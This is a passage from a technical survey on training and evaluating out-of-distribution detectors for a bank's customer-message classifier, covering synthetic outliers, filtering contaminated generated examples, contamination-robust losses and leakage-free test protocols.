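The alternative is to train on the labelled examples together with artificial ones from another source. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives a theoretical case for this, and reports that it worked on five real datasets. The reasoning is easiest to see if the artificial examples are spread evenly. Let p(x) be the density of ID data at a point x, a(x) the density of labelled OOD examples, and u the constant density of the artificial ones. With N ID examples and M OOD examples, of which a share s are real, the best classifier flags x if

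$$p(x)<\frac{M}{N}\Big[s\,a(x)+(1-s)\,u\Big]$$

For a message unlike any labelled OOD example, a(x) is zero. The classifier still flags the message if p(x) is below M(1 − s)u/N, so it treats anything rare enough in the ID data as OOD. Without artificial examples, s is 1 and this threshold is zero. If p(x) is also zero, training doesn't constrain the classifier's answer, which is how a detector trained on shirts can lose its ability to flag boots.

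Artificial examples spread evenly through a 768-dimensional space don't work, because almost none would fall near a realistic message. Practical methods need examples that resemble real data.

Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, call the problem open-set supervised anomaly detection. A detector trains on many normal images and a few labelled anomalies, and must find both the anomaly classes it has seen and new ones. Their system, DRA, has one shared network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and four scoring parts, or heads:

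- The seen head learns to separate the labelled anomalies from normal images. It averages the scores of the most anomalous 10% of image patches, since a defect may cover only a small area.
- The pseudo head does the same with artificial anomalies. For most datasets, these are normal images in which a random rectangle, with altered colours, has been moved to another place.
- The residual head subtracts the image's features from the average features of five normal images, and learns from the differences. It trains on both the labelled and the artificial anomalies.
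- The normality head looks at the image as a whole and learns what normal images have in common.

The anomaly score adds the outputs of the first three heads and subtracts that of the fourth:

$$S(x)=g_s(F_x)+g_p(F_x)+g_r(F_r-F_x)-g_n(F_x)$$

F_x is the grid of features for image x, F_r is the average for the five normal images, and each g is a head. Unlike GOLD's examples, the moved rectangles start from normal images, so they don't depend on which anomalies people labelled. The seen head can specialise in the labelled class while the pseudo head learns something else, although both still affect the shared network.

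### Results on anomaly classes absent from training

Ding and colleagues label anomalies from only one class and test on all the others, which they call the hard setting. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a similar test for industrial parts. The table shows AUROC with ten labelled anomalies, averaged over the choice of labelled class. KDAD trains on normal images alone, and DevNet uses the labelled anomalies without artificial ones. The last column shows results for MPFM, a newer method.

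| Dataset | KDAD | DevNet | DRA | MPFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 77.9 | 84.7 | 93.5 | 96.6 |
| Metal nuts | 73.4 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 98.3 |
| Woven fabric (AITEX) | 58.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| Solar cells (ELPV) | 73.7 | 70.2 | 76.6 | 83.2 |
| Mars photographs (Mastcam) | 64.4 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 81.5 |
| Endoscopy images (Hyper-Kvasir) | 40.3 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 87.3 |

DevNet did worse than KDAD on solar cells and Mars photographs, and with a single labelled anomaly it also did worse on carpet. On the other datasets, labelled anomalies of one class helped detect anomalies of the other classes. KDAD uses a different network, so these gaps isolate the effect of the labels less cleanly than the relative scoring bias that Ye, Chen and Zheng measured.

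DRA beat KDAD on all six datasets. To find out why, Ding and colleagues added DRA's heads one at a time on four of the datasets. Adding the pseudo head to the seen head raised AUROC on carpet from 78.8 to 82.4 but lowered it on endoscopy images from 80.6 to 73.0. With all four heads, the scores were 93.5 and 84.4. Artificial anomalies alone therefore did not reliably improve detection, and much of the benefit came from comparing images with normal ones.

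The source of the artificial anomalies mattered, as it did for GOLD. On carpet images, replacing the moved rectangles with unrelated images from other collections lowered AUROC from 93.5 to between 75 and 78, no better than the seen head alone. On endoscopy images, outside medical pictures worked better than moved rectangles (84.4 compared with 75.1) because the rectangles often did not look like lesions.

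*Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPFM, which puts more effort into modelling normal data. It represents normal data as 32 clusters instead of one, so that an unusual but normal item doesn't look like a defect. It learns a transformation that moves normal images towards these clusters and pushes labelled anomalies away. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier methods because their artificial anomalies cover a limited range and may inherit biases from the training data. However, MPFM also makes artificial anomalies by altering the known ones, so its gains may come more from its better model of normal data.

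Even MPFM does much better when the labelled anomalies can come from any class. With ten drawn at random from all the classes, its AUROC was 99.2 on woven fabric, 96.8 on Mars photographs and 96.5 on endoscopy images, 9 to 18 points higher than in the hard setting. The two settings use slightly different test sets, but the gap is large enough to show that joint training reduces the effect of selection bias without removing it.

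Results on time series are weaker. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, argue that hand-designed alterations produce only variations of familiar patterns. They take the normal examples that contribute least to training and change their internal features in the direction that most increases the error on validation data. With one labelled class, their method scored 81.9 on pen movements from handwriting but only 62.5 on heart recordings, while DRA scored 72.7 and 56.2 respectively. The researchers deliberately left 2% of unlabelled anomalies in the normal training data, and these could belong to any class. Their method looks for such examples and relabels them as anomalies, so it may have trained on real examples of the supposedly unseen classes in the test.

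### When the detector labels its own examples

The bank could also expand its set by pseudo-labelling, which means adding messages from its own unlabelled logs that the current detector is confident about, then retraining. Hossain and colleagues tested this with their detector of anomalous network nodes. On three networks whose anomalies were relabelled minority classes, removing pseudo-labelling lowered AUROC by 3.8 to 6.5 points. On three networks with real fraud labels, removing it raised AUROC by 0.6 and 1.0 points on two and made no significant difference on the third.

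Their explanation is that a relabelled class is a coherent group by construction, so examples similar to a known anomaly are usually anomalies too. Real fraud may not form such a group. Three networks of each type are too few to rule out other causes, but the explanation is also relevant to text. The held-out classes in Banking and CLINC150 are coherent groups, so they may make expansion look more useful than it would be on a bank's logs, where unusual messages can be unrelated, such as a question about probate and a description of a strange letter.

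None of these anomaly detection methods has been shown to work on customer messages, but the bank can likewise use different methods for different kinds of request. To catch more requests of the kinds its staff found, it can expand its labelled set with loosely matched questions from a broad collection. For other kinds, it can add both mixtures of known messages and requests proposed by a language model, and use a separate score for distance from supported messages. If it keeps the scores separate until the end, the bank can also see which score catches each kind of request it left out of training.

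## Filtering out bad examples and limiting the harm of those that remain

Some of the bank's artificial examples will be bad, whichever method it uses to make them. The most harmful are supported requests labelled "other", because they train the detector to turn away customers the bank could have helped. In one audit, they made up half of a generated set. The bank can filter out many of them and choose a training loss that limits the harm from the rest. But several of these remedies also discard or ignore the examples most useful for training, which are new requests that the current detector mistakes for known ones.

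### Three faults and three comparisons

A synthetic example can be bad because it belongs to a known class, lies so far from the known classes that the detector learns nothing from it, or repeats other examples. If a bank asks a language model for customer requests it doesn't support, the model might write "where has my card gone", which is a lost-card report, a sonnet about volcanoes, and forty versions of "can I get a mortgage". The bank has to compare the lost-card report with the known classes to catch it. It can detect the sonnet by its distance from customer messages in general, but it can detect the repeated mortgage requests only by comparing them with each other.

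Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, use a simple model to show why remote examples help little in training. Their theorem is about image detectors under deliberate tampering, but the calculation also works without tampering. Suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ID examples, 4 for real OOD examples and d for the training outliers. A classifier that gives equal weight to the ID examples and the training outliers puts its boundary halfway between them, at d/2. If d is 4, the boundary is at 2 and the classifier detects 98% of real OOD examples. This recall falls to 50% if d is 8 and to 2% if d is 12.

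In this one-dimensional case, the bank could undo the damage by resetting the threshold, since the score still rises in the right direction. A neural network may need more than a new threshold. As with the borrowed film reviews, it can learn to reject remote text without learning where the known classes end. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the varied photographs used to train two existing detectors with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise, and the detectors became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

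A second theorem in the same paper shows why the training outliers should be varied. If they are all at one point, and the real OOD inputs are equally far from the ID data but on the opposite side, the classifier accepts them all. If the outliers surround the ID data evenly, the classifier can draw a closed boundary and make almost no errors. Nobody can surround messages evenly in 768 dimensions, but the result is consistent with the shirt and sneaker experiments, where adding a second kind of example helped a lot.

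### Half of a generated set can belong to known classes

Xu, Ren and Jia checked CoNAL's output by hand, starting with the class names generated by GPT-3 that remained after the synonym filter.

| Dataset | New class | Known class | Not a plausible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 40.0% | 52.2% | 7.8% |
| AG News | 81.7% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| Emotion | 83.9% | 11.1% | 5.1% |
| TACRED | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% |

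Results on TREC-10 were poor because its classes are so broad. One of them, "entity", covers all objects and events, so a name that looks new can still belong to it.

The researchers then read 400 generated news items, 100 for each choice of held-out class. Only 41% came from new classes, while 50.5% came from known ones, and most of the rest were ungrammatical or weren't news. Without proposed class names in the prompt, the share from new classes was 26%. Over 80% of the proposed class names were new, so most of the contamination on AG News arose when GPT-J wrote the text, because it could imitate news but often drifted from the class it was given.

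Rewriting has the same problem. In *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (2022), Lang, Zheng and colleagues reproduced ODIST's method and paid crowd workers to label 1,000 of the rewrites. Up to 39% still expressed a known request. ODIST's high precision on CLINC150 is poor evidence that its rewrites were cleaner. Shu and colleagues point out that balanced batches give bad rewrites little weight, so even methods that mix ID and OOD text had high precision.

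### What a filter does to 1,000 examples

In a set of 1,000 examples with the same proportions as the news audit, 410 would be new, 505 known and 85 neither. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the new examples and 20% of the known ones.

| | New | Known | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 410 | 505 | 44.8% |
| After filtering | 369 | 101 | 78.5% |

The last column leaves out the 85. The filter keeps 90% of the new examples and 20% of the known ones, which multiplies the ratio of new to known by 4.5, from 0.81 to 3.65. For 95% of the remaining examples to be new, the ratio would have to reach 19, so a filter that keeps 90% of the new examples could keep only about 4% of the known ones.

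A second filter with the same error rates would raise the share to 94% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. They probably wouldn't be, because the 101 known requests that get through the first filter are likely to be the oddly worded ones, and a similar filter would let many of them through again.

The share of new examples also doesn't show which ones the filter removed. Discarding 41 examples matters little if they were a random tenth, but it leaves a gap in the training set if they were the only requests about overdrafts.

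### Filters that compare meanings

ODIST keeps a rewrite only if a language model judges that it contradicts the original message. Shu and colleagues tested this filter by training on the rewrites with and without it, using CLINC150 with 25% of classes known and no distance boundaries. The filter raised precision from 98.4% to 99.5% and recall from 34.0% to 37.5%. Recall can rise with fewer examples because the remaining ones resemble each other more and the known classes less. Bad rewrites had little weight in this test, so the filter might matter more in a system that trains heavily on the "other" class.

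The test compares a rewrite only with its source, so it can let through another known request, as with the hotel booking. Comparing each rewrite with all the known classes wouldn't be enough, because contradiction is the wrong relation to test for. Neither a mortgage enquiry nor a transfer contradicts a balance enquiry. A better test would check whether the rewrite makes any request on the bank's list.

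CoNAL's thesaurus filter checks class names before any text is generated. It removed 21% of the proposed names on Emotion and 20% on TREC-10, but only 2% on AG News and TACRED, whose class names are rarely ordinary words with listed synonyms. Even on TREC-10, the filter kept "person" as a supposedly new class. A filter on names also cannot catch a business story written under the heading "technology".

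Mirzaei and colleagues filter both words and images. They collect words close in meaning to a known class, such as "nail" for "screw", and drop any whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold. An image generator then turns pictures of screws into pictures of what the remaining words name, and a second threshold removes images that still look like known ones. However, an example can be very similar to a known class without belonging to it. "Open a joint account" and "open an account" are nearly the same sentence, but the bank supports only one of them. A strict threshold would delete the unsupported request, which is a better training example than a less similar one.

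A current language model can apply the bank's own criterion by checking whether a generated message makes one of the 77 supported requests. The bank does this before training, so the model can be slow. But the model's mistakes will be consistent, so judging more messages won't average them out. *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) found such a limit on performance when it trained classifiers of network nodes on labels from a language model. About ten accurate human labels per class did nearly as well as a large number of the model's labels, and twenty per class did better than any number of them. A stronger model would raise the limit, but the bank would still need people to check a sample of its judgments.

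### Rules about form, repetition and distance

Rules about form are easy to apply but catch only some bad examples. A TACRED example must name exactly two things, one marked as the subject of a relation and one as the object. Xu, Ren and Jia discarded everything else, which was about 90% of what GPT-J wrote, so their 100,000 examples took roughly a million attempts. The rule ensures that an example fits the task but does not check whether its class is new. Abbas and colleagues remove invalid, very long, very short, low-quality and repetitive text, but describe no check for known classes.

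If the bank removes repetition by deleting messages with nearly identical wording, it may treat "can I open a joint account" and "can I close a joint account" as duplicates, but it would keep forty mortgage requests written in different styles. Grouping messages by what they ask for, then limiting the size of each group, is slower but reduces repeated requests even when their wording differs.

In PnPOOD, Rawat and colleagues filter out generated sentences that are far from the known texts. They average the BERT vectors of the known texts to find a centre, measure each generated sentence's distance from it, and keep those closest to the edge of the known cluster. The main results don't separate the effect of this filter from that of the generated text.

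A single centre suits a classifier whose ID data cover one subject, such as newsgroup posts about computers, better than it suits a bank, whose messages cover several. If transfers are at (0, 0) and savings at (4, 0), the centre is at (2, 0), where there may be no messages. A distance filter can also increase contamination, because known requests are never remote. If it removed half of the 410 new examples above and none of the 505 known ones, the known share would rise from 55% to 71%. The bank should therefore remove known requests first.

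Some recent image methods control how far each example is from the known data as they generate it, so less needs filtering afterwards. *BOOD* (2025) moves the representation of a known image step by step until it crosses the classifier's boundary, continues for a set number of steps, and turns the result into a picture. *GOOD* (2025) corrects an image generator at every step, using either a score from the classifier's outputs or the distance to the nearest known examples. It aims to produce outliers of varying difficulty near the boundary.

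### When the present detector chooses the training data

The easiest filter to build uses the bank's existing detector and keeps a generated message only if the detector flags it as OOD. GOLD uses a version of this in which three existing detectors vote. The drawback is that the filter keeps only messages the detector can already recognise as OOD.

Let ρ_k be the share of kind k among the new generated messages, and r_k the detector's recall on that kind. The detector keeps a fraction r_k of them, so the share after filtering is

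$$\rho'_k=\frac{\rho_k\,r_k}{\sum_j\rho_j\,r_j}$$

Suppose a language model writes 100 messages of each of three kinds.

| Kind | Generated | Detector's recall | Kept | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 100 | 95% | 95 | 54% |
| Mortgages | 100 | 60% | 60 | 34% |
| Overdrafts | 100 | 20% | 20 | 11% |

Filtering introduced selection bias into a balanced set by removing most of the overdraft requests, the kind of example the detector most needs to learn. The 20 overdraft requests that remain are also the easiest of the original 100.

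The same thing happens to the known requests. A detector with a 5% false positive rate keeps 5% of them, and these are the messages it already wrongly flags, such as "my top-up was there and now it isn't". Training on them with the label "other" reinforces the mistake. Yet the filter looks excellent by the earlier measure. If the 410 new examples were split equally among the three kinds, it would keep about 239 of them and 25 of the 505 known ones, so 90% of the examples kept would be new.

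*AP-OOD* notes that the choice of auxiliary data determines the shape of the boundary between ID and OOD. With this filter, the old boundary helps to choose the data for the new one. Similarly, in *GOOD* and *BOOD*, the classifier being improved also guides the generation. These methods are less exposed to this bias because they target examples near the boundary instead of keeping the ones that are easiest to flag.

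There are reasons to think the effect is limited. Detectors that work in different ways miss different messages, so a vote covers more kinds of message than any one voter. A new classifier can also generalise beyond its training examples, and GOLD's detector outperformed its voters, though partly because of its real seeds. The published averages don't show whether it improved on the kinds its voters had missed. Chen and Yu compared voting with no voting, which changes both the amount of contamination and the mixture of kinds, so the improvement they found doesn't show whether the effect is limited.

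The bank could test for this bias directly by having people sort a few hundred candidates by kind and mark which ones are really new. If the vote keeps far fewer of the kinds that the voters detect poorly, it has introduced the bias. To find out whether the bias does harm, the bank could train two detectors on sets of the same size and contamination, one chosen by the vote and the other drawn at random from the sorted candidates. It would then compare their recall on real messages of each kind at the same false positive rate. Circularity is a real problem if the detector trained on the vote's choices does worse on the kinds the voters detect poorly.

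Reading the rejected messages can recover training examples that the automatic filter would have thrown away. In the example, the detector rejects about 651 candidates, of which 171 are new requests it can't yet recognise. If staff read 100 rejected messages at random, they can expect to find about 26 such requests.

### Why outlier exposure reacts so strongly to known requests

Some bad examples will get through any filter, and their effect depends on the loss function. In *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024), Fukuda and Aizawa point out that the outlier exposure loss is largest where the classifier is most confident, which is usually on known inputs. A balance enquiry mislabelled as an outlier therefore affects training more than a true outlier does.

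Near such an enquiry, the ordinary loss and outlier exposure pull in opposite directions. Let p be the density of correctly labelled training messages of class y at some point, and q the density of contaminated examples there. Minimising the sum of the two losses gives class y the probability

$$f_y=\frac{p+\lambda q/K}{p+\lambda q}$$

With four classes, λ = 1 and q half as large as p, class y gets 0.75, and the classifier still picks the right class by a wide margin. If q is ten times p, class y gets 0.32 and each of the others 0.23. The correct class still leads, but a little noise in training can reverse the order. If there are no training messages nearby, p is zero and all four classes tie.

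This fits CoNAL's experimental results. When Xu, Ren and Jia trained with outlier exposure on their 100,000 generated examples, accuracy on TREC-10's known classes fell from 96.6% to 71.3%. On the other three datasets it fell by at most 1.3 points. TREC-10 had only about 2,800 training examples, which means many regions must have contained generated questions and few real ones.

They tested this explanation by varying the number of generated and real examples. On TREC-10, outlier exposure reduced accuracy once there were more than about 100 generated examples. On AG News, they kept 100,000 generated examples and cut the number of real ones. Compared with ordinary training, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about 35% with 30 real examples and by more than 25% with 300. With fewer than 3,000 real examples, even OOD detection was worse than with ordinary training.

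### CoNAL's contrastive confidence loss

A detector that scores inputs by confidence doesn't need equal probabilities on OOD examples. It only needs lower confidence on them than on known ones. Let c(x) be the classifier's highest class probability for x. For one known example and one generated example, the requirement is c(x_ood) ≤ c(x_id). If the pair is in the wrong order, a natural penalty is the amount by which it is wrong:

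$$\max\left(0,\;c(x_{ood})-c(x_{id})\right)$$

Averaging this over all pairs and adding the usual classification loss gives the contrastive confidence loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{id}\sim D_{in},\,x_{ood}\sim D_{out}}\left[\max\left(0,\,c(x_{ood})-c(x_{id})\right)\right]$$

Xu, Ren and Jia set λ to 1 and draw 40 examples of each type at every step, which gives 1,600 pairs. The second term compares pairs, as AUROC does, but it adds up how far the misordered pairs are from the right order.

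We can compare the two losses using a four-class classifier, two generated examples and one real message. The first generated example is a new request to which the classifier gives a top probability of 0.60, with the rest split equally among the other three classes. The second is a misplaced balance enquiry with a top probability of 0.97. The real message has a confidence of 0.95.

| | New request (0.60) | Misplaced known request (0.97) |
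|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, amount above its minimum | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Contrastive confidence loss | 0 | 0.02 |

Outlier exposure penalises the misplaced request eight times as much as the new one, and keeps lowering the classifier's confidence on it until that confidence reaches 0.25. The contrastive loss stops once the classifier is no more confident on the misplaced request than on the real message. Even if every generated example were a known request, the contrastive loss could reach zero with the classifier's confidence at 0.99 on every message, so it never forces the classifier to give up a correct answer.

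With this loss, accuracy on TREC-10 was 96.4%, almost the same as with ordinary training. In a controlled experiment, the researchers replaced the generated text with real TREC-10 questions from the held-out class and mixed in increasing shares of unseen questions from the known classes. Accuracy fell steadily under outlier exposure but stayed level under the contrastive loss. Since the researchers knew every example's true class, this is good evidence that contamination caused the drop in accuracy, at least on this small dataset.

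The contrastive loss performs worse than outlier exposure when the examples are clean. With real text from the held-out classes, outlier exposure had the higher AUROC on all four datasets, including 98.8 against 91.7 on AG News and 89.0 against 63.1 on TACRED, and it reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. Once the model's confidence on a new example is below its confidence on the known ones, the contrastive loss provides no further training signal, whereas outlier exposure continues to separate them. Even with generated text, outlier exposure had the higher AUROC on AG News (85.5 against 82.6) and TACRED (53.5 against 50.9), both of which have far more training data than TREC-10.

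### Limiting how hard a confident example can push

Fukuda and Aizawa keep the aim of equal probabilities but stop the loss from growing without limit. Outlier exposure adds up −log p over the classes, and −log p becomes infinite as p approaches zero. It can also be written as an endless sum, which they cut off after t terms:

$$-\log p=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}\;\approx\;\sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

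(The paper prints n! in place of n, which makes no difference to the first two terms.) With t = 2, the sum can't exceed 1.5. More importantly, the shortened sum changes how hard training pushes on the classifier's highest logit. Under outlier exposure, that push is 0.35 for the new request in the table and 0.72 for the misplaced one. With the shortened sum, it is 0.028 and 0.007. All the pushes are smaller, which a larger weight on the loss can offset, but the new request now has four times as much influence as the misplaced one.

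The method was tested on CIFAR-10, with known images deliberately mixed into the outliers. The table shows the average false positive rate at 95% recall over six collections of OOD images.

| Outliers that were really known images | Outlier exposure | Shortened sum |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28.1% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 8.7% |

At 50% contamination, outlier exposure had already improved to 6.6%, which left less room for the shortened sum to improve the result. CoNAL's news examples had about the same level of contamination, but it was much less harmful here than the TREC-10 results would suggest. However, this classifier started from a network already trained on known images and had 25,000 correctly labelled ones, and the OOD images were house numbers, textures and scenes. The measures cover only detection, not accuracy on the known classes.

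If training can tolerate this much contamination, the bank could train on its raw logs. *LoD* (2025) argues for using such unlabelled data, which come from the inputs a system receives in use. If 5% of the bank's messages are OOD, treating a month of logs as pseudo-OOD examples means 95% contamination, the highest level in the table. The kinds of request included would then not depend on a generator or filter.

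However, this loss identifies known inputs only by the classifier's confidence. A request for a joint account that the classifier confidently classifies as an ordinary account enquiry is treated as contamination and has almost no effect on training. A filter built from the present detector has the same weakness. The contrastive loss handles such requests better, because it still lowers the classifier's confidence on them until it is below that on real enquiries.

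### Soft labels

A classifier with an "other" class allows a different remedy, which is to give a doubtful example a mixture of labels. Lang and colleagues do this in their method, ASoul. An encoder maps every known message and pseudo-OOD example to a vector of length 1. Each pseudo-OOD example x then gets a label based on its neighbours:

$$l_g(x)=\alpha\,l_p(x)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j a_j\,l_p(x_j),\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

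Here l_p is the original label, which is entirely "other" for a pseudo-OOD example, and z is the vector for x. The weights a_j add up to 1 and are larger for closer neighbours. With the paper's settings, α = 0.11 and τ = 0.1, the neighbours supply 89% of the label.

Suppose a rewrite turns "my card has vanished" into "my card has disappeared", which is still a lost-card report. If real lost-card messages have 70% of the neighbour weight and other pseudo-OOD examples have 30%, the new label is 62% "lost card" and 38% "other". Two classifiers that share the encoder then refine this label. Each trains on a weighted average of the label (90%) and the other classifier's prediction (10%).

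The table shows F1 on OOD inputs, first with every pseudo-OOD example labelled "other" and then with soft labels. Both versions also use distance boundaries.

| Dataset and examples | 25% of classes known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, mixtures | 84.9 → 91.5 | 80.6 → 81.7 | 65.6 → 72.6 |
| Banking, rewrites | 87.1 → 89.8 | 81.3 → 81.5 | 72.0 → 69.0 |
| CLINC150, mixtures | 93.3 → 95.4 | 89.7 → 91.7 | 87.2 → 88.2 |
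| CLINC150, rewrites | 93.4 → 94.0 | 90.6 → 91.4 | 85.9 → 86.5 |
| StackOverflow, mixtures | 93.6 → 94.8 | 85.5 → 89.7 | 73.6 → 75.8 |
| StackOverflow, rewrites | 94.4 → 95.6 | 89.6 → 90.5 | 75.2 → 73.8 |

Mixtures improved in all nine settings, by up to 7 points. Rewrites improved in seven but got worse on Banking and StackOverflow with 75% of classes known, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. The starting scores for rewrites are identical to those Shu and colleagues published, so they may come from that paper instead of a new run, which would make small differences less reliable.

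Soft labels also helped with sentences borrowed from unrelated corpora, which rarely contain a known request, so some of the gain is unrelated to contamination. On CLINC150 with 25% of classes known, F1 for those sentences rose from 48.8 to 55.8. Lang and colleagues suggest that soft labels prevent overconfidence in general. The choice of mixture still matters. F1 on CLINC150 fell by 0.4 to 1.6 points when they removed the neighbour step, and by 0.9 to 2.6 points when they instead spread a little probability evenly over all the classes.

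Soft labels depend on the encoder, just as a filter depends on its detector. If the encoder places a joint-account request among ordinary account enquiries, most of the request's label becomes "account enquiry", and the model learns the wrong answer. Contaminated examples can also keep their wrong labels when they are close together. If a hundred lost-card reports are wrongly labelled "other" and lie close together, each has many neighbours with the same label, so its own label barely changes. Filtering out most of them first makes the neighbours' labels more reliable.

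### Choosing a loss for the filtered set

No source gives a level of contamination below which outlier exposure becomes the better choice, and the results on TREC-10 and CIFAR-10 suggest that the level depends on how many real messages the classifier has. The bank can test which loss works better at its own level of contamination. Its staff first label 100 of the filtered examples by hand, which estimates a contamination of 21.5% to within about 8 percentage points. They then take a set of examples they have checked and add supported requests, kept out of the classifier's training data, until the contamination matches that estimate. Finally, they train with each loss on this set and choose between the losses by comparing recall on real OOD messages and accuracy on supported requests.

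## Testing the detector on kinds of input it was not trained on

A detector can score almost perfectly on the kinds of OOD input it was trained on and still miss most others. The bank therefore has to test it on kinds of OOD input that were not used to build it, and on supported requests in unfamiliar wording. In one benchmark, a detector trained on mixtures and borrowed sentences matched the best alternatives on ordinary wording, but did much worse than all of them when the wording changed.

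### Why a random split flatters a detector

Suppose the bank has 1,000 OOD messages, some real and some generated, and randomly assigns 80% to the training set and the rest to the test set. If 40 are about mortgages, about 32 go into the training set and 8 into the test set. A good score on those 8 shows only that the detector can recognise a kind of message it was trained on. Even a kind with just five messages has only a 0.03% chance (0.2 to the fifth power) of being entirely in the test set, so a random split almost never tests the detector on an unseen kind.

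Messages from one source also share a style. If a language model wrote all the OOD messages, its typical phrasing appears in both parts of the split, and a detector that has learned only that phrasing will do well. Collecting more messages from the same source doesn't fix this, just as a larger sample doesn't remove the effect of selection bias in the sample-size theorem of Ye, Chen and Zheng.

### Three datasets instead of two

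Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter test for image detectors, called OD-test:

1. Train on a source dataset, which is the ID data. For a detector based on confidence, this means training an ordinary classifier.
2. Use a second dataset as OOD examples to settle whatever the first step left open. This may be just a threshold, or it may be a whole classifier that separates the two datasets.
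3. Test on new source images and a third dataset, in equal numbers, so that guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

They ran every compatible combination of seven image datasets and two types of random noise, which came to 308 triplets per method.

A classifier trained to separate the first two datasets was almost perfect on new images from both. When the third dataset supplied the OOD images, its average accuracy fell to 68%. The source images still came from the same dataset, so most of the new errors were probably on OOD images. If the classifier still accepted every source image, it flagged only 36% of the OOD ones.

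A test with two datasets can also rank the wrong detector first. Shafaei and colleagues found that such a test most overrated the methods with the most freedom to fit the second dataset. ODIN, which thresholds an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence, was the best method on larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Newer detectors would score higher, but any detector that learns from OOD examples can overfit to them in the same way.

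The bank needs to change two things about OD-test. The published results are averages over many combinations, which can hide a failure on one kind of input. The second dataset is always a single collection, although the researchers advise using the most varied outliers available in practice. The bank should therefore leave out one kind of OOD message at a time, as in the earlier check of its labelled set, train on all the others, and report the result for each kind separately.

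### A test for the bank

1. Divide the supported messages into three sets, for training, for choosing the threshold and for testing. Collect a fourth set that makes the same requests in new wording.
2. Sort the real OOD messages into kinds and set one kind aside.
3. Build the detector without that kind. It must also stay out of the prompts for the language model, the filters and the choice of loss. If a setting has to be tuned on OOD examples, use another kind that is missing from the training set.
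4. Choose the threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate on the second set of supported messages.
5. Measure recall on the kind set aside, and the false positive rate on the test messages and on the reworded ones.
6. Repeat for every kind, and report each recall and the lowest.

The third step leaves open whether to keep generated mortgage requests, which a language model may produce without having seen a real one. Keeping them shows how well the bank's whole procedure would have worked, while deleting them shows how well the detector handles a kind of request that the staff did not anticipate and the model did not generate. When Xu, Ren and Jia tested CoNAL, they took a middle course, deleting the true held-out label but keeping its near-synonyms. The bank should run both versions, since the difference measures how much the generated mortgage requests helped.

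Here are invented results for two detectors, both with a false positive rate of 5%.

| Kind set aside | Test messages | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music and weather | 400 | 99% | 92% |
| General knowledge | 400 | 98% | 90% |
| Mortgages | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| Overdrafts | 60 | 70% | 75% |
| Bereavement | 40 | 10% | 70% |
| All messages together | 1,000 | 92.4% | 88.1% |

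Detector A has the higher overall recall because 80% of the test messages are off-topic, but it misses nine out of ten messages from bereaved customers. Overall recall can hide this kind of weakness in real data too. If Zhang and colleagues had pooled RoBERTa's recall on 1,000 off-topic messages (97.0%) and 350 unsupported banking requests (78.4%), they would have reported 92.2%.

The lowest measured recall partly reflects bad luck. If a detector's true recall is 80% on each of ten kinds of message, and the bank has 40 test messages per kind, the lowest of the ten measured recalls will be about 70% on average. The bank should collect more messages of the kind with the lowest recall before concluding that the detector is weak there.

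All these kinds come from messages that the staff noticed. As a final check, the staff can read a random sample of 1,000 messages from a later month, including those where the assistant didn't seem to fail. If 5% of that month's messages are OOD, the sample will contain about 50 of them, possibly including kinds that nobody had labelled.

### How information about the test gets in

To test a detector on a kind of input it hasn't seen, the developer has to keep that kind out of the data used to tune the threshold as well as the training set. Zhang and colleagues trained only on supported requests, but chose each threshold on development data containing the same type of OOD message as the test. On their version of the Banking dataset, with five training examples per class, RoBERTa handled 62.1% of supported requests correctly with a threshold tuned for off-topic messages and 43.0% with one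 tuned for unsupported banking requests. A bank receives both types of message and has to use one threshold for them.

Rashwan and colleagues avoid this leak by choosing DROID's threshold on supported requests alone, in one of two ways. The first accepts a fixed share of those requests, such as 95%, which is sound. The second, which they use for most results, tries thresholds from 0 to 1 and keeps the one with the best accuracy on those requests. But when every request is supported, raising the threshold can only turn correct answers into rejections. A threshold of 0 is therefore always among the best, so this rule doesn't explain how they arrived at a useful value such as 0.7.

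Borrowed training text can resemble the test set too, as the borrowed images may have done for Wang and colleagues. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) guards against this by training detectors only on far OOD data when they will be tested on near OOD data, and vice versa. That is stricter than the bank needs, but the bank should at least remove any borrowed or generated text that closely matches the test messages.

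With language models, the leak can happen before the developer starts. CLINC150 and Banking have been public for years, so a model's training data may have included them, labels and all. Deleting a class name from the model's proposals, as Xu, Ren and Jia did, removes only the most obvious benefit of that exposure. The bank can avoid the problem more easily than researchers can by testing on its private logs, which can't have been in the training data of a model that never had access to them.

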